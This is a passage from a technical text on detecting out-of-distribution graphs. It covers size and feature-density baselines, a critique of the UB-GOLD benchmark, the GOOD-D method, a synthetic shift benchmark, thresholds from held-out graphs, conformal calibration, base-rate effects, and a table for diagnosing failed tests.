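where $\hat F(q)$ is the share of ID graphs whose value is at most q. A graph of median size scores 0, and a graph larger than 99% of the ID graphs scores 3.9. Cai and colleagues use this form for how well a node's features agree with its neighbours'. When the aim is only to find out whether a dataset contains a size clue, the developer can try both directions and take the better one. That would be cheating if the count were competing with other detectors.

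If node count separates ID from OOD graphs nearly as well as the autoencoder does, the developer can repeat the test on graphs matched by size. This means keeping only the ID and OOD graphs that have a counterpart in the other set with the same numbers of nodes and edges, then scoring them again. If the AUROC falls from 90% to 55%, the original result mostly reflected differences in size.

Feature density is a stronger baseline. The version that Cai and colleagues call D1 fits one Gaussian to each ID class, with a shared covariance matrix Σ, and scores a node by

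$$S_{D1}(x)=-\ln\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_k,\Sigma).$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of ID nodes in class k and $\mu_k$ is that class's mean feature vector. D1 ignores edges. An autoencoder that can't beat it on a feature shift adds nothing useful on that shift.

Graph kernels are the usual structural baseline. The Weisfeiler–Leman kernel counts how often each colour from the Weisfeiler–Leman test occurs in a graph, and treats graphs with similar counts as similar. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) then learns a boundary around the ID graphs. Like standard GNNs, the kernel can't distinguish a hexagon from two triangles, but it has no decoder, so it can't copy its input.

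Published kernel results may understate how well this baseline can perform. On AIDS, UB-GOLD reports 52.6% for the Weisfeiler–Leman kernel with an SVM, while Lu and Yan found that node count alone reaches at least 99.2%. A kernel that compares raw colour counts should be sensitive to such a large difference in size, so UB-GOLD's settings may have removed that difference.

### Swapping roles and separating the errors

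Each test should run in both directions, with the second model trained on what was OOD for the first. *Raising the Bar in Graph-level Anomaly Detection* does this for classes, making N tests from a dataset with N classes. The same can be done with two datasets or the two sides of a size split, if each side has enough graphs to train on. UB-GOLD runs each of its ten dataset pairs in only one direction, so its results can't show whether a detector ranks the same dataset as more novel regardless of which one it was trained on.

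Lu and Yan show how much the choice of anomalous class matters, even within one benchmark. UB-GOLD's convention is to treat the smaller class as the anomaly, but on BZR, COX2 and PROTEINS_full it uses class 0, the larger one. When Lu and Yan made class 1 the anomaly on these datasets, three of their 12 detectors fell below 40% with checkpoints chosen without labels. All three learn a vector for each graph by contrastive training, then apply a standard outlier detector to the vectors.

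Test labels also should not be used to select the model. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest test AUROC, instead of the one that performed best on held-out normal graphs, raised the average AUROC by 4.8 points with class 0 anomalous and 5.0 points with class 1. These gains were in addition to any from other settings that UB-GOLD had already tuned with labels. A developer who expects to have no OOD examples should fix the settings before testing and report whatever results follow.

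An evaluation of a reconstruction detector should also report separate AUROCs for the structure error and the feature error. Suppose the structure error gives 35% and the feature error gives 70%. If the two are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, their sum gives 54%, which is close to chance even though the feature error is useful and the structure error is reversed. Testing both errors in both directions produces four figures, which show much more clearly what went wrong than one average does.

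### UB-GOLD

UB-GOLD is the broadest comparison of graph-level detectors so far. It compares 18 methods on 35 datasets covering four scenarios. The methods are four graph-kernel baselines, four that apply an outlier detector to vectors from a self-supervised network, and ten end-to-end neural detectors. The reported performance figures are upper estimates because Wang and colleagues used the test labels to choose the settings.

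The table gives mean AUROC by scenario for six of the methods, calculated from the results for each dataset. The number of datasets is in brackets. The last column gives each method's average rank among all 18.

| Detector | Toxicity (4) | Held-out class (11) | Other dataset (10) | Size, scaffold or assay split (10) | All 35 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGNET | 68.2 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 3.4 |
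| GOOD-D | 69.0 | 73.2 | 80.2 | 60.3 | 71.1 | 4.1 |
| OCGTL | 66.2 | 69.5 | 73.7 | 79.4 | 73.1 | 5.4 |
| GLADC | 66.7 | 70.6 | 76.6 | 48.4 | 65.5 | 7.0 |
| GraphDE | 62.9 | 59.5 | 64.0 | 56.8 | 60.4 | 10.6 |
| Weisfeiler–Leman kernel with SVM | 58.6 | 52.2 | 52.8 | 67.8 | 57.6 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues classify two methods as reconstruction-based, GLADC and GraphDE. By average rank, GLADC comes fifth and GraphDE tenth. The top four are three contrastive methods (SIGNET, CVTGAD and GOOD-D) and the one-class method OCGTL. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to reconstruction errors that don't indicate whether a graph is OOD.

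That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is a poor test of it because GLADC also uses contrastive training and GraphDE scores graphs by a probability. UB-GOLD includes neither a plain graph autoencoder nor MUSE. GraphDE's figures are also doubtful because of the sign error that Lu and Yan found in the code. If the published results came from that code, choosing settings by test AUROC would have favoured settings where the wrong sign happened to work.

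GLADC is competitive in the first three scenarios but useless on average in the fourth. On the four drug splits by size or scaffold, it scores between 38.4% and 41.0%, which is worse than guessing, while the kernel with an SVM scores between 86.0% and 92.3%, better than every other method except OCGTL. These results contradict Wang and colleagues' conclusion that end-to-end methods consistently beat two-step methods such as the kernel with an SVM.

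Another test compares detection of graphs close to the training data (near-OOD) with detection of more distant graphs (far-OOD). On AIDS, where the near graphs are the other class and the far graphs come from DHFR, GOOD-D scores 87.8% on the near graphs and 99.0% on the far ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that near-OOD graphs are harder to detect. On ZINC, where the split is by size, GLADC scores 11.6% on the near graphs and 35.6% on the far ones, which seems to fit that conclusion.

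An AUROC of 11.6% means that GLADC separates the near graphs from the ID graphs well, but in the wrong order. Reversing its score would give 88.4% on the near graphs and only 64.4% on the far ones. In UB-GOLD's main test on the ZINC size split, GLADC scores 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, though a search for settings with high test AUROC would tend to avoid those that strongly reverse the scores.

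### GOOD-D as a rival method

Contrastive detectors such as GOOD-D do well enough in UB-GOLD to be the natural comparison for an autoencoder. Many contrastive methods delete nodes or edges to make a second version of a graph, then train a network to give both versions similar vectors. Liu, Ding and colleagues object that these deletions can turn an ID graph into an OOD one. Changing a few bonds in aspirin, for example, may produce a substance with different properties, and a network trained to give both molecules similar vectors will also do so at test time.

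GOOD-D therefore leaves the edges alone and gives its second encoder structural features in place of the ordinary ones. Besides a node's degree, these include its chances of being revisited by a random walk,

$$s_i=\big[T_{ii},\,(T^2)_{ii},\,(T^3)_{ii},\dots\big],\qquad T=AD^{-1},$$

where D is the diagonal matrix of degrees. In both a hexagon and a pair of triangles, a walk returns to its starting node after two steps with probability ½. After three steps, the probability is 0 in the hexagon and ¼ in a triangle. GOOD-D's second encoder can thus distinguish two graphs that a standard GNN with identical node features confuses.

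GOOD-D scores a graph by adding up the disagreement between the two vectors of each node, the disagreement between the two vectors of the whole graph, and how poorly the graph fits the clusters that the ID graphs form. It has no decoder, so it is not limited to graphs that an inner product can rebuild.

GOOD-D's results vary widely between papers. On the IC50 size split, Shen and colleagues reported 91.6% for it in their comparison with PGR-MOOD, but UB-GOLD reports 50.7%. On the EC50 size split, the figures are 92.5% and 56.6%. The two papers share several authors, but different molecule samples or settings may explain the gap. The gap is far larger than most improvements reported in this field, so anyone comparing an autoencoder with GOOD-D should run both on the same split instead of copying a published number.

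### Synthetic graphs with known shifts

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark in which they control what changes between datasets. Each graph has 1,200 nodes in three classes, with 16 features per node and about 12 edges per node. The graphs are heterophilic (nodes link mostly to other classes), neutral, or homophilic (nodes link mostly to their own class), and there are ten datasets for each setting. Half of the nodes in the main test graphs are OOD.

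The feature shift uses two directions in feature space that are unrelated to class. The variance of ID features is four times as large along one direction as along the other. For OOD nodes, Cai and colleagues rotate this pattern by up to 45 degrees, which preserves the length of each feature vector. The structural shift rewires edges as described earlier, keeping degrees and features fixed. A third shift introduces unseen classes by moving the class centres.

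The eight detectors tested included two simple scores based on a classifier's output. Mean AUROC stayed close to 50% under the feature shift, the structural shift and both together, and ranged from 45.1% to 63.6% with unseen classes. D1 reached about 80% on the unseen classes in all three kinds of graph. On neutral graphs it scored 79.5%, compared with 61.1% for GPN, a detector that estimates the density of each class in a learned code and spreads the evidence along edges.

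A rough calculation explains why D1 does so well. At the strongest setting, the centre of an unseen class lies three noise standard deviations from the centre of the class it replaces. Across 16 features, the squared distance to the nearest known centre averages about 16 for an ID node and 25 for an OOD node, with standard deviations of about 5.7 and 8.2. That gives an AUROC of about 80%. The features therefore contain enough information to separate ID from OOD nodes this well, but the learned detectors lost much of it.

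Accurate classification of ID nodes did not ensure good detection of unseen classes. On homophilic graphs, the classifier behind three of the detectors classified 98.4% of ID nodes correctly, yet the detectors' AUROCs on unseen classes were only 58.6% to 61.0%. Spreading scores along the edges didn't help either. On neutral graphs, it lowered one detector's result from 59.9% to 57.5%.

D1 does worse on the feature shift than on unseen classes, and it stays near chance on the structural shift, where the features don't change. None of the eight detectors scores nodes by reconstruction error, so the benchmark indicates how difficult these shifts are but not how an autoencoder would do on them. Adding an autoencoder would be useful, especially if its structure and feature errors were reported separately.

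### A threshold from held-out ID graphs

A deployed detector needs a threshold score above which it flags a graph as OOD. The simplest method is to use a high percentile of the scores of held-out ID graphs. A threshold at the 95th percentile should falsely flag about 5% of future ID graphs.

The threshold must be set on in-distribution (ID) graphs that the autoencoder didn't train on, because it usually reconstructs its training graphs slightly better than new ones. Suppose reconstruction errors average 0.50 on training graphs and 0.53 on new ID graphs, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the developer wants a 5% false alarm rate and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training errors, which is 0.582, the detector will flag about 15% of new ID graphs.

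An upper threshold misses OOD graphs that have unusually low errors. In the idealised community example, the training graphs have a mean error of 0.611 with a standard deviation of 0.058, and the unseen graphs have a mean error of 0.441. A detector can instead use two limits, set to flag the highest 2.5% and the lowest 2.5% of ID errors. The lower limit is then about 0.497, and roughly 92% of the unseen graphs fall below it. The overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, but the upper limit is higher than before, so the detector misses more OOD graphs with high errors.

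### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns the percentile rule into one with a guarantee. It compares the new graph's score with those of m held-out ID graphs and computes

$$p(G)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\,S(G_i)\ge S(G)\}}{m+1}.$$

The detector rejects the graph if p is at most a chosen level α. If three of 99 held-out graphs score at least as high as the new one, p is 4/100 = 0.04, so a detector with α = 0.05 rejects the new graph.

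The guarantee holds because, if the new graph is ID and its score is exchangeable with the other 99, every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. Ignoring ties, the new graph therefore has a 5% probability of being among the top five. This is true for any score, including a bad one. The guarantee limits false alarms on ID graphs but does not limit missed OOD graphs. For example, a score that is reversed, so that OOD graphs score lower than ID graphs, can satisfy the guarantee and still miss every OOD graph.

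Exchangeability is a strong condition. It fails, for example, if the held-out graphs are last year's molecules and this year's acceptable molecules are harder to rebuild. The scoring rule must also be independent of the held-out graphs and the new one, so graphs used to choose a checkpoint can't also be used to calibrate the threshold. Cai and colleagues' detector CGOD uses one set of ID graphs to learn how to vary its inputs and a separate set for calibration. MUSE would need calibration graphs that neither of its two autoencoders was trained on. If a detector keeps adjusting to the test graphs, the original guarantee no longer holds.

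The scores of nodes in the same graph depend on one another because nodes exchange messages. Cai and colleagues note that conformal guarantees are still possible if the calibration nodes are a random sample and the method doesn't depend on the order of the nodes. So a random sample of known ID nodes from the same graph is much safer for calibration than nodes from an older graph, whose neighbours may have been different.

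The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 held-out graphs and α = 0.05, the actual false alarm rate for one particular set typically lies between 1.7% and 10%. With 999 graphs, the range narrows to between 3.7% and 6.4%. Very small sets can make detection impossible. BZR, for example, has 17 ID test graphs. With that many held-out graphs, the smallest possible p is 1/18, or 0.056, so a detector with α = 0.05 would never reject a graph.

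### When OOD graphs are rare

When OOD graphs are rare, most alarms can be false even at a false alarm rate of 5%. Suppose a company screens 10,000 molecules, of which 1% are OOD, and its detector has this false alarm rate and catches 60% of the OOD molecules. It correctly flags 60 of the 100 OOD molecules and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 ID ones. Only 11% of the 555 alarms are correct, and the detector misses 40 OOD molecules.

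In general, if a share π of the graphs are OOD, the detector catches a share r of them, and f is the false alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

UB-GOLD's size, scaffold and assay tests have 500 ID and 500 OOD graphs. In these tests, the same detector would raise 300 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 92% of its alarms would be correct. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common OOD graphs are. The area under the precision–recall curve does depend on this, which is why Cai and colleagues report that area separately for each share of OOD nodes.

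For half of its alarms to be correct when 1% of graphs are OOD and recall is 60%, the company would need a false alarm rate of about 0.6%. A stricter threshold usually lowers recall along with false alarms, so the company would need a better score. Conformal calibration at that false alarm rate needs at least 164 held-out ID graphs to reject anything, and many more for a stable rate.

A high AUROC is only weak evidence that a detector works well at low false alarm rates. In the synthetic benchmark, GPN's AUROC on unseen classes is 61.1%, clearly above chance. But a threshold that accepts 95% of ID nodes also accepts 91.6% of OOD nodes, so GPN detects only 8.4% of them. A developer who knows roughly how many alarms people can inspect should use that number to choose the false alarm rate and report recall at that rate.

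### Diagnosing a failed test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC far below 50% | Wrong sign in the code, or OOD graphs that are easier to rebuild | Inspect the scores of a few graphs, then swap ID and OOD |
| AUROCs for the two directions add up to about 100 | The score follows a fixed property of the graphs | Compare the ranking with node count and density |
| Node count does as well as the autoencoder | The test populations differ in size | Match ID and OOD graphs by nodes and edges |
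| Combined score near 50% | Structure and feature errors cancel out, or neither is informative | Calculate an AUROC for each error |
| Rewired ID graphs get normal errors | The model copies its input or has learned too little | Compare with a smaller model and with masking |
| Random halves of the ID data look different | One half was in the training data, or the code treats the halves differently | Trace how each graph reaches the detector |
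| More false alarms than planned | Threshold set on training graphs, or ID data that have changed | Recalibrate on recent held-out ID graphs |
| High AUROC but mostly false alarms | OOD graphs are rare | Calculate the share of correct alarms at the expected rarity |
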